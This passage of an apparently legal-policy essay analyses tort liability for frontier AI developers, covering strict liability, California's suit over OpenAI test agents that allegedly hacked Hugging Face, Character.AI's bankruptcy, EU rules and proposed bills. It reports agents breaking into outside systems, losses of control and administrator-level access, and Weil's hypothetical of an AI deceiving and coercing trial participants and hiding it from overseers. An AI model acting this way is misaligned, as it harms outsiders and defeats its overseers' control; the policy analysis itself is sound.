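A claimant could avoid having to prove fault by persuading a court that training or testing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. American courts often take their tests from the Restatements, summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a judge weighs six factors:

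- how high the risk of harm is to people, land or belongings
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from common usage
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The *Restatement (Third)* sets two conditions for strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage.

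Weil's point that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe supports strict liability, since it implies that reasonable care cannot remove the danger. Nonprofits that sued five developers on 12 November 2026 similarly allege that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Several of the companies' leaders have publicly described AI as a possible threat to humanity, which helps support the claim.

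The "common usage" factor depends on how a court describes the activity. Driving is in common usage because many people do it, while blasting is not. Millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models, which suggests that training is not in common usage. The comments to the *Restatement (Third)* complicate this argument. They treat the transmission of electricity as common usage even though few companies do it, because power lines run through the whole community and almost everyone benefits from them. A developer could say the same of its models. The comparison is weaker for the July test, in which OpenAI ran an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, because no customer was using that model.

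Developers have a better argument, which is that reasonable care could prevent the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical at a rail yard near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the chemical's shipper strictly liable, reasoning that the leak had probably resulted from carelessness, which negligence law could deter. Developers could respond the same way to Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack. He calls it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed test environment without proper oversight. If a better environment would have stopped the agents, the incident is evidence of negligence, not of a danger that care cannot remove. A claimant can argue both negligence and strict liability, but evidence for one tends to undermine the other.

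The requirement of a risk of physical harm is another obstacle in cases like Hugging Face's, because stolen credentials and exposed datasets don't physically injure anyone. Claimants could meet it more easily if a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Courts would probably reject strict liability for ordinary chatbots. The case for it is stronger when a developer trains or tests a system whose dangerous abilities it cannot reliably contain, but no American appeals court has yet applied the doctrine to AI.

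### A victim that did not sue

Delangue told CNN that Hugging Face would not sue because the company, with about 200 employees, lacked both the resources and the desire for long litigation against the largest AI developers, according to the Russian report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He also said the industry needed cooperation more than confrontation. The company could still sue, since the federal hacking statute gives victims two years to do so.

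Hugging Face's decision not to sue leaves the public with less deterrence. A lawsuit could have produced OpenAI's internal records and a ruling that applied to later cases, which would have benefited every other company with a computer on the internet. But Hugging Face would have paid the legal costs and received only its own damages. Victims in this position will sue less often than is needed to deter harm.

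Other private parties can fill the gap only in part. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed the suit Constantin reported in September, which asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the coalition that sued in November wants to use California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws to block further development of the most advanced models. But a private party suing under the unfair competition law must itself have lost money or property, while an attorney general does not need to show any loss. California's Supreme Court has accepted an organisation's diversion of staff time as a loss of money or property in some circumstances, so these groups may qualify.

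### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties he may name later. His first claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. His second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

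California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments while assuring the public that the experiments were strictly controlled. He also relies on warning signs that OpenAI missed before the attack and on more than 80 losses of control that he says the company reported to his office. He alleges that in another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

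OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the company had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

Bonta wants an injunction requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also seeks the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, disgorgement of profits, and civil penalties. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the penalty at $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

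The total depends on what counts as one violation. The statute does not define the term, so judges decide case by case. The table shows totals for the two named defendants at $5,000 per violation, using several possible numbers of violations.

| If each of these is a violation | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | about 700 | $3.5 million |
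| Action that Hugging Face reconstructed | about 17,600 | $88 million |
| Californian misled about safety (invented number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

Suppose again that a better-sealed test environment costs $20 million. At $5,000 per violation, it would have to prevent 4,000 violations before the avoided penalties covered its cost, so penalties for 80 incidents would deter very little. Penalties can be large when a case concerns misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeal court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for hundreds of thousands of violations in its marketing of pelvic mesh. But a developer could reduce that exposure by promising less about safety, without making its tests any safer. The penalties also do not rise with the damage, since one escape counts the same whether it costs the victim $3 million or $3 billion.

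Disgorgement may add little, because a court would have to work out what profit OpenAI made from testing a model it had not released. Public nuisance law could cost the company more. A court can order a defendant to pay for removing the nuisance. In 2019, three companies that sold lead paint settled such a case in California for $305 million. Courts in other states are less receptive. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend public nuisance law to opioid marketing.

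A frontier developer probably has most reason to fear an injunction. An order to stop testing until the environment is secure could delay a release by months, and a judge can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys.

Other states have gone further and asked courts to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. In September, Florida sought an order that would bar the company from developing them without outside oversight, and its request was still pending in mid-November. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the suits that eight attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts. Besides penalties, they want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. These requests come close to licensing by court order. A judge who granted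 one would have to decide what counts as adequate oversight or alignment, because no statute defines either.

### Character's bankruptcy

Character's case shows what can happen to claimants when a developer runs short of money. In January 2026, Character and Google, which had licensed Character's technology and rehired its founders, agreed in principle to settle several families' claims, including Garcia's. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune found no admission of liability in the filings. Kentucky then brought the first suit by a state over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026), and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

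Character filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October. Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* and Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) confirm the filing. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. In its court papers, the company estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It said it hoped to resolve all the legal claims against it together.

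A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims are usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. States can continue suits to enforce their laws, but they cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy.

By early December, Character had agreed to two sales worth $44.7 million in total. Attorneys general who opposed the sales asked the court to postpone the approval hearing by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). The company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so two months of losses would equal more than a third of the combined price.

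It is too early to say what the remaining claimants will receive. Their prospects may depend on whether they can also hold Google liable, because Google can pay and Character may not be able to. Lawsuits were only one cause of the collapse, alongside the cost of computing power and staff. But claimants are still competing for a small company's remaining assets, even though the alleged harm was to individual users and far smaller than a catastrophe.

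### The European Union

EU legislation has settled some questions that American courts are still debating. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, and it cannot exclude that liability by contract. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

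The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may then try to disprove it. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.

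These rules would have helped the families suing Character more than they would help Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim compensation. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. The directive does not cover a model that a developer is still testing internally, because the developer has not placed it on the market. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence gives manufacturers less reason to investigate dangers nobody yet understands.

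The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims, which could have covered claims by businesses as well as individuals. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that member states and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. Fault-based claims therefore remain under national law, which varies considerably. For example, French law allows recovery of purely economic loss caused by negligence, while German law generally does not.

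## Proposals to widen or limit developers' liability

American legislators and advocates have proposed both widening and limiting developers' liability. Some drafts would not require victims to prove that a developer was careless. Others would protect a developer from lawsuits if it publishes safety reports or passes an inspection. Few have become law, and some are only model bills, which advocacy groups write in the hope that a legislator will introduce them.

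### The ARCH Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, released the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for American states. The bill declares the development, training and release of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make a developer strictly liable for any catastrophic harm its model caused. No American appeals court has yet decided whether these activities are abnormally dangerous. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends strict liability mainly by arguing that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence.

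The ARCH Act covers companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), the same threshold used in SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers. These companies are liable for any of their models that can work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and are capable of causing a catastrophe. Because the threshold applies to the company rather than to each model, this includes smaller models trained with fewer operations. A company that stays below the threshold is not liable under the Act, however dangerous its model, and this gap will widen as developers learn to get more from each calculation.

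Catastrophic harm means any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of other assets vital to the state
- more than $1 billion in property damage over 12 months

The deaths or injuries can come from one event or from separate events over 12 months, as long as one developer's models caused them. Deaths among chatbot users could therefore add up to 100. But a family suing on this basis would have to prove at least 99 other deaths as well as its relative's. If the total was 99, the families could not rely on the Act and would have to prove fault or a defect.

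The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so the company could have relied on the Act only if a court had treated its platform as critical infrastructure. The Act does not cover harms of that size, which are the ones courts are best able to compensate.

Claimants above the thresholds must still prove causation. In the institute's own example of a catastrophe, a model helps a terrorist develop a bioweapon. The Act stops a developer from arguing that its model acted autonomously, but it has no similar clause about human criminals, so the developer could still argue that the terrorist was the legal cause of the deaths. The Act also lacks the EU directive's rules on disclosing evidence and presuming a causal link, although the laboratories that hold the records needed to prove fault also hold those needed to prove causation.

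When several frontier developers have contributed to a model, the Act makes everyone in this "chain of development" jointly and severally liable, which means that victims can collect the full amount from any of them. The one that pays must then recover the others' shares. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets trains a model, a second with $1 billion modifies it, the result does $10 billion of damage, and a court finds the second developer 60% responsible. Victims can collect all $10 billion from the first developer, which can recover at most $1 billion from the second and so pays at least $9 billion despite being only 40% responsible. Large developers would therefore have a reason to check who modifies their models and whether those companies could pay.

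Only companies above the computing threshold belong to the chain. The Act imposes no liability on a small firm that strips the safeguards from a published model, or on cloud providers, universities, ordinary users or businesses that build products on a model. All of them remain liable under other law.

The Act has a special rule for developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. The developer is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the weights, or of models derived from them, for five years after release. It is less clear whether the developer is liable after that. A victim could try to rely on the Act's general liability clause, which has no time limit and does not mention foreseeability, but the developer would reply that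 the special rule applies instead.

Developers often use contracts to pass their liability to the businesses that buy their models. The Act voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's losses from liability under the Act. It also overrides arbitration clauses and caps on damages. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and a state attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, or more if the harm involved critical infrastructure. The usual maximum under California's Unfair Competition Law is $2,500.

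The ARCH Act does not require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets. This is a serious omission in a law that applies only to very large harms, because a developer may be unable to pay for them. The Act's ban on indemnities could make the problem worse. A liability insurance policy is a contract in which another party agrees to indemnify the developer, so a literal reading of the ban would void the policy. A court might well reject that reading, because the bill's findings are about contracts with smaller businesses. But state laws against indemnities in construction contracts often expressly exempt insurance, and the ARCH Act should do the same.

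For harms below the thresholds, the Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model and list factors to help courts decide whether the model is defective. Distributors and deployers, the businesses that put a model to use, could share liability with the developer (Future of Life Institute, 2026). A New Jersey bill, A5607, is also aimed at harm to consumers. Victims cannot use ARCH or its companion bill until a state passes it.

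### Federal bills for claimants

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, sets no minimum level of harm. It classifies AI systems as products, which would end the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a service. A claimant could sue over a careless design, an inadequate warning, a broken promise about the product or a dangerous defect. Only the last two claims would not depend on whether the developer took reasonable care. In a design case, the claimant would have to identify a reasonable alternative design, as many states already require, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". If a developer broke a safety regulation, its product would automatically count as defective with respect to the risk the regulation addressed, but compliance would not guarantee a successful defence.

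The bill would also allow claims for financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. If an AI agent shut down a payment network, a customer who lost money could have a claim even though nothing physical was damaged. But the bill lists only individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General as those who may sue. It omits companies, although it elsewhere defines a claimant as any person, including corporations, and promises liability for harm to businesses. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court to overlook the omission. It would also have to deal with the bill's requirement that a product be defective at the time of sale or distribution, since OpenAI had not released the model that attacked it.

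AI LEAD, unlike the ARCH Act, would partly address insolvency by letting victims collect from the deployer if the developer cannot pay or is beyond the court's reach. A bank that licensed a model from a poorly funded start-up would therefore have good reason to ask about the start-up's finances and insurance. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, the bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards. Developers would probably challenge that rule as unfair because they could not have considered it when they released their models.

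Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, the Trump America AI Act, on 18 March 2026. According to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft has liability rules much like AI LEAD's and adds a duty of care for chatbots. It would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Its effect on state law is harder to predict because it overrides some state AI rules but lets states give greater protection. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the draft leaves the common law in place.

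| Proposal | Standard of liability | Who may sue | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence, broken warranty, or strict liability for a defect | Individuals, classes, state and federal attorneys general | Overrides only conflicting law; states may protect people more | Introduced September 2025 |
| Blackburn draft | Negligence, broken warranty and strict liability | Private claimants, among others | Overrides some AI rules; keeps the common law and stronger protections | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
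| ARCH Act | Strict liability for catastrophic harm | Anyone suffering the harm, classes, state attorney general | Adds to existing state law | Model state bill, July 2026 |

Two proposals from October 2026 respond more directly to AI agents that attack outsiders. Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue a developer whose agents harmed them. Hugging Face was such a third party. But the proposal is still at the stage where a legislator asks for comments before introducing a bill.

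Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the same month. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. The federal hacking statute currently excludes claims for negligently designed software, so this change would matter greatly to a company in Hugging Face's position. The bill also provides for criminal liability.

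Congress could also override liability that states create. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses a draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, which would block state laws on model development for three years but spare laws of general application. An ordinary negligence claim would probably survive, but a state's ARCH Act might not, because it applies only to frontier developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate negotiators' draft from September that would impose a federal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

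### Bills that protect developers

Illinois's SB 3444 defines catastrophe much as the ARCH Act does but would have the opposite effect on liability. It applies where a model contributes to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier developer would not be liable for such harm if it had published its safety protocols and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, partly because it hoped to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that transparency should not excuse companies from accountability. Both companies took these positions in April 2026, while the bill was still before the legislature.

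Under negligence, the $20 million precaution in the earlier example saves a developer $100 million in expected damages. Under SB 3444, the developer could publish its reports, skip the precaution and expect to pay nothing unless a court found the omission reckless. The public would learn more about the developer's safety practices, which has some value, but the developer would lose most of its financial reason to improve them.

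Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, proposed a more demanding exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025). A government would license private organisations to set safety standards and inspect developers that chose to take part. A developer that passed would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models but would still be liable for its own wrongs. The exchange would therefore not have protected OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, where no customer was involved. Ball does not reject tort law in general, and his draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, is meant to reinforce the common law during a three-year "national learning period" that would hold back a patchwork of state AI regulations.

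Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, certification by a private body would have given a developer a defence in lawsuits over injury and property damage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a later version in 2026. If a certification law has no provision on liability, a certificate cannot block a claim, but a developer may still show it to a jury as evidence of care.

These protections are called safe harbours, and they vary in strength. An immunity defeats the claim outright, while a rebuttable presumption makes the court assume that a certified developer was careful unless the claimant proves otherwise. If the developer in the example obtained a certificate without buying the $20 million precaution, and claimants could overcome the presumption in 40% of cases, it would expect to pay $40 million in damages, so buying the precaution would still save it money. If the certificate gave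 it immunity instead, it would buy the precaution only if the certifier required it.

An immunity therefore makes the certifier's judgement decisive, and developers would choose and pay their certifiers. A lenient certifier could attract more business and would not have to pay for any accident that followed, which is why Weil prefers insurers to hired auditors. Ball answers that the government could withdraw a bad certifier's licence. That might work against an obviously negligent certifier, but if officials could reliably spot subtler failures, there would be little need for private certifiers.

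Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act (S. 2081) would give developers a narrower immunity, covering errors that arise when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use AI in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the model's main design specifications and a model card, a document describing the model, PYMNTS reports. The immunity would not cover fraud, knowing misrepresentation or uses outside professional work, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. It makes sense when a trained professional is well placed to catch the error and already owes the patient or client a duty of care, but less so when the professional cannot check the model's answer.

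The Fulcrum describes a federal framework that would give developers broader protection: they would not be responsible when a third party misused their tools. If Congress adopted it without exceptions, tort law would give a developer no financial reason to stop a customer from making a weapon, even after its own safety system had identified that customer.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Much of this disagreement is about how large a role tort law should have. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would rely mainly on regulation and use lawsuits to deal with harms that regulators had missed or not yet addressed. Weil replied in the article where he called tort law the centrepiece of AI governance. He would start with liability and add regulation for problems that liability cannot solve.

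Strict liability and regulation differ most sharply over precautions that nobody has yet identified. Strict liability encourages developers to find them, but a regulation cannot require them. However, a regulator can demand a dangerous-capability test before release and stop the release if the model fails, whereas a court normally has to wait for someone to bring a claim.

Weil's position is stronger for accidents that a developer can pay for. For larger ones, his plan depends on compulsory insurance and a new form of punitive damages, which neither the ARCH Act nor the AI LEAD Act includes. Passing either bill would therefore give tort law a bigger role, but it still wouldn't be a sufficient safeguard against the largest harms. Van der Merwe and his co-authors want tort law to fill gaps in regulation, but Congress has not set binding safety standards for frontier models. For now, American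 courts have to apply ordinary tort rules to most of what such regulation would cover.

### Objections to wider liability

Developers often warn that more liability would discourage innovation. Liability is meant to discourage some of it, but the objection is more serious when much of the benefit goes to people who do not pay the developer. If a model helped researchers find a drug, for example, the developer would earn only its subscription fees.

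Under strict liability, a developer drops the earlier $60 million project because its full cost is $70 million. If the project would also bring the public $30 million in benefits that the developer cannot charge for, the total benefit would be $90 million, and society would lose $20 million when the developer drops it.

With immunity, the developer would go ahead with the project but have no reason to buy the precaution. Expected harm would rise to $100 million, leaving society $10 million worse off than with no project. A grant of slightly more than $10 million, combined with strict liability, would make the project profitable and preserve the incentive to take the precaution. This supports Weil's preference for rewarding benefits directly, though a government would have to estimate benefits that nobody can measure well. A negligence rule would also produce the right result here, because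 the developer would take the precaution and go ahead, leaving the remaining losses with the victims.

The objection that liability would hinder innovation has only limited historical support. DT Next's *Product liability*, an editorial, cites the law professor Bryan Choi's observation that lawmakers imposed strict liability on early aviation. Air travel still grew enormously. This suggests that a dangerous new industry can survive strict liability, though the liability may have harmed aviation to some extent.

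Open-weight developers have the best case for special treatment. They give away a model whose benefits spread widely, earn little from most of its uses and cannot recall it when they discover a danger. Under the ARCH Act, they could face five years of liability for what strangers do with it. Some would stop publishing their most capable models, and researchers and small companies would lose access. But the inability to recall a model also makes its release more dangerous, so exempting open weights would remove the incentive for caution where mistakes are hardest to correct. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports experts' warning that liability is harder to establish when several parties have modified an open model. The ARCH Act makes it easier for victims to find a defendant, but it does so by holding the original developer liable for changes it did not make. Requiring the harm to be foreseeable limits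 this liability. Before publishing the weights, a developer could also reduce its exposure by testing how easily others can remove the safeguards.

Liability may also make developers secretive. OpenAI's admission that it missed warning signs would help a claimant prove negligence, so other companies may investigate less or write less down. Strict liability reduces this incentive because the claimant no longer needs evidence of carelessness, although records that prove causation could still be used against the company. Lawmakers can also require incident reports and limit their use in court. American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from damages suits, so that investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays. A similar rule for AI would protect candour while restricting victims less than SB 3444, because they could still sue with other evidence.

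Juries add further uncertainty, because two juries could hear the same evidence about a model's training and disagree about whether the developer was careful. Strict liability removes that question but leaves juries to decide causation and the size of the award. The ARCH Act would add uncertainty about which law applies. It covers a model that was merely available in the state that passed the Act, so a victim injured elsewhere could try to sue under it. One state could in effect set the rule for the whole country, and developers would probably challenge this as unconstitutional.

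A single federal standard would make liability more predictable without reducing it. The AI LEAD Act would not quite provide one, since states could still add stronger protections. A federal law that overrode those protections would give developers more certainty, but it would prevent states from going further if Congress set the standard too low.

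## Charging developers for harms too large to compensate

Ordinary damages cannot make a developer pay for harm beyond its assets and insurance. Three proposals try to charge for that excess. Weil would add it to the damages for smaller accidents. Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, would collect it from the developer's rivals. Trout would have the government charge a fee before training begins.

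### Adding the catastrophe to a smaller award

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes punitive damages that would not require malice or recklessness. In one example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part and hides this from its overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total.

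The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would award each participant another $20 million. He reasons that the developer was lucky, because it presumably thought the system was safe and could not have been confident that the fault would appear in a drug trial before causing something much worse.

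Weil gives a formula for one claimant's punitive damages in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the claimant's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from all the outcomes for which nobody could collect compensation.
- CP is the claimant's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct.
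- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the claimant's injury, meaning how far precautions against the injury also reduce that risk.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. At $10 million a life, the expected cost, N, is $80 billion. If the developer expects 20 smaller accidents, all equally harmful and equally relevant to the larger danger, it would owe another $4 billion in punitive damages for each one.

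Suppose that ten of the accidents are deceptions like the drug trial, with an elasticity of 0.9, and ten are billing errors, with an elasticity of 0.1. The average is 0.5, so each deception costs the developer $7.2 billion in punitive damages and each billing error costs $0.8 billion. The total is still $80 billion, but the developer has far more reason to prevent deceptions than billing errors.

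The result also depends on how a court measures CT. Weil defines it as the harm the developer should have expected, but he suggests estimating it from the harm the system caused, because the developer will presumably withdraw the system after it fails. The drug-trial award uses this simpler method, dividing the whole $2 billion among the 100 participants. If such an accident had only a one-in-five chance, the developer would have expected to pay $400 million for a $2 billion risk. To charge for the full risk, the court would have to award $10 billion.

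Claimants need not receive all the money, because deterrence depends on what the developer pays. Weil would send part of it to an AI safety fund, and Hanson's own scheme would also give some of the damages to a wider group than the victims. Diverting money this way would give people less reason to get hurt on purpose, but claimants must keep enough to make suing worthwhile. A share of a multibillion-dollar award might have changed Hugging Face's decision.

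### If no smaller accident comes first

Under Weil's scheme, a developer pays nothing until somebody wins a claim over a smaller accident. If the developer in the illustration has only a one-in-five chance of causing such an accident, the award has to be $400 billion to cover the $80 billion expected cost of the risk. Few firms could pay that. A developer with $100 billion in assets could pay no more than that amount, so its expected payment would be $20 billion, a quarter of the cost of the risk.

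More generally, let q be the chance of one successful claim and A the developer's assets. The expected punitive payment is

q × min(N / q, A) = min(N, qA)

With N at $80 billion and A at $100 billion, the developer faces the full cost only if q is at least 80%.

The developer's assets also limit how large a risk the scheme can price. This developer can pay at most $100 billion in total, which, at $10 million a life, is the expected cost of a 1.25-in-a-million chance of extinction. Weil told AXRP that the award for a 50% chance of existential catastrophe would be too big to collect, but even a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction would produce an award of $80 trillion. The threat of bankruptcy might still stop a developer from going ahead, but it would not make the developer treat a one-in-1,000 risk as worse than a one-in-10,000 risk, because either award would bankrupt it.

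Weil thinks the scheme can work without many accidents, as long as a dangerous system is very likely to cause a smaller harm first. If developers expect to pay for that smaller harm, they may prevent it too. He gives two reasons to expect smaller harms first. A system's goal might extend no further than finishing its task, so it would have no reason to avoid getting caught afterwards. Or a system might swindle people for money or take over a server in a failed attempt to seize power.

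The events of 2026 partly support Weil. OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems without causing a catastrophe, which shows that harms small enough for a court to handle can occur before a catastrophic one. But a more capable system might conceal its faults until it could do far more damage. The Hugging Face case also shows that an accident does not always lead to a claim, which lowers q. Weil accepts that some kinds of catastrophe may occur without any near misses first, and says they would require other policies.

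### Suppressing the warning instead of the danger

A developer might prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil calls this a potential Goodhart problem, after the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. He responds that the formula should give heavy weight to elasticity.

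His formula also prevents the developer from lowering its expected punitive damages just by reducing the number of smaller accidents. If it cuts the expected number from 20 to ten without reducing the risk of extinction, the punitive damages for each accident rise from $4 billion to $8 billion, so the expected total remains $80 billion. Halving the risk of extinction would reduce that total by $40 billion.

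This safeguard fails once the award exceeds the developer's assets. If the developer with $100 billion cuts the chance of a successful claim from 80% to 20%, its expected punitive payment falls from $80 billion to $20 billion, although extinction is just as likely. Developers are therefore most tempted to suppress warnings when the uninsurable risk is large and accidents are already rare, which is when society most needs the warnings.

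Weil's scheme could give developers another reason not to look for dangers, since test results that show a risk of catastrophe could raise N at trial. The definition of N includes what the developer should have known, so ignorance would not be a complete defence. But the claimant would have to show what a test that nobody ran would have found.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan considers this problem especially serious for AI because society relies on the developers themselves to discover the risks. He argues that no change to liability rules can adequately solve it, and wants regulation that lets the government or neutral experts check whether developers are investigating the dangers properly. Such checks would also limit the damage from the suppression problem, since inspectors do not have to wait for an accident.

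### Can a court estimate the risk?

Under Weil's scheme, the court would estimate N as a reasonable person would have when the developer trained or released the system. He suggests using model evaluations, which test what a system can do and what it tends to do. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is able to follow it, and another would estimate the chance that the system would follow it if able. If both chances are one in 1,000, that route has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding up the expected harm from all the routes tested gives a minimum for N, since evaluators will probably miss some routes.

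Evaluators may use the accident to decide which routes to harm to examine, but it should not raise their estimates of the risk, because the developer did not know it would happen. Yet Weil also expects that the way a system failed will show what the developer should have known. Jurors would have to consider the accident when judging what the developer should have known but ignore it when estimating the risk, which is difficult after hearing from its victims.

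In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts to produce ad hoc estimates that vary widely and leave out much of the available information. He also thinks smaller accidents that correlate with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. He argues that a developer facing such uncertain awards might rather spend money on lawyers than on safety.

Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, and that juries can be inaccurate as long as they are not biased in one direction. But errors in both directions cancel out only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $80 billion, but half of juries would award $10 billion and the other half $150 billion. The average award would be right, but a developer with only $100 billion could not pay the larger award in full, so its expected payment would be $55 billion.

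### Hanson's fixed formula

Hanson's formula, in which the damages multiply with each warning feature that contributed to the harm, would leave less to a jury's judgement. *Foom Liability* lists eight features:

- the system improves itself
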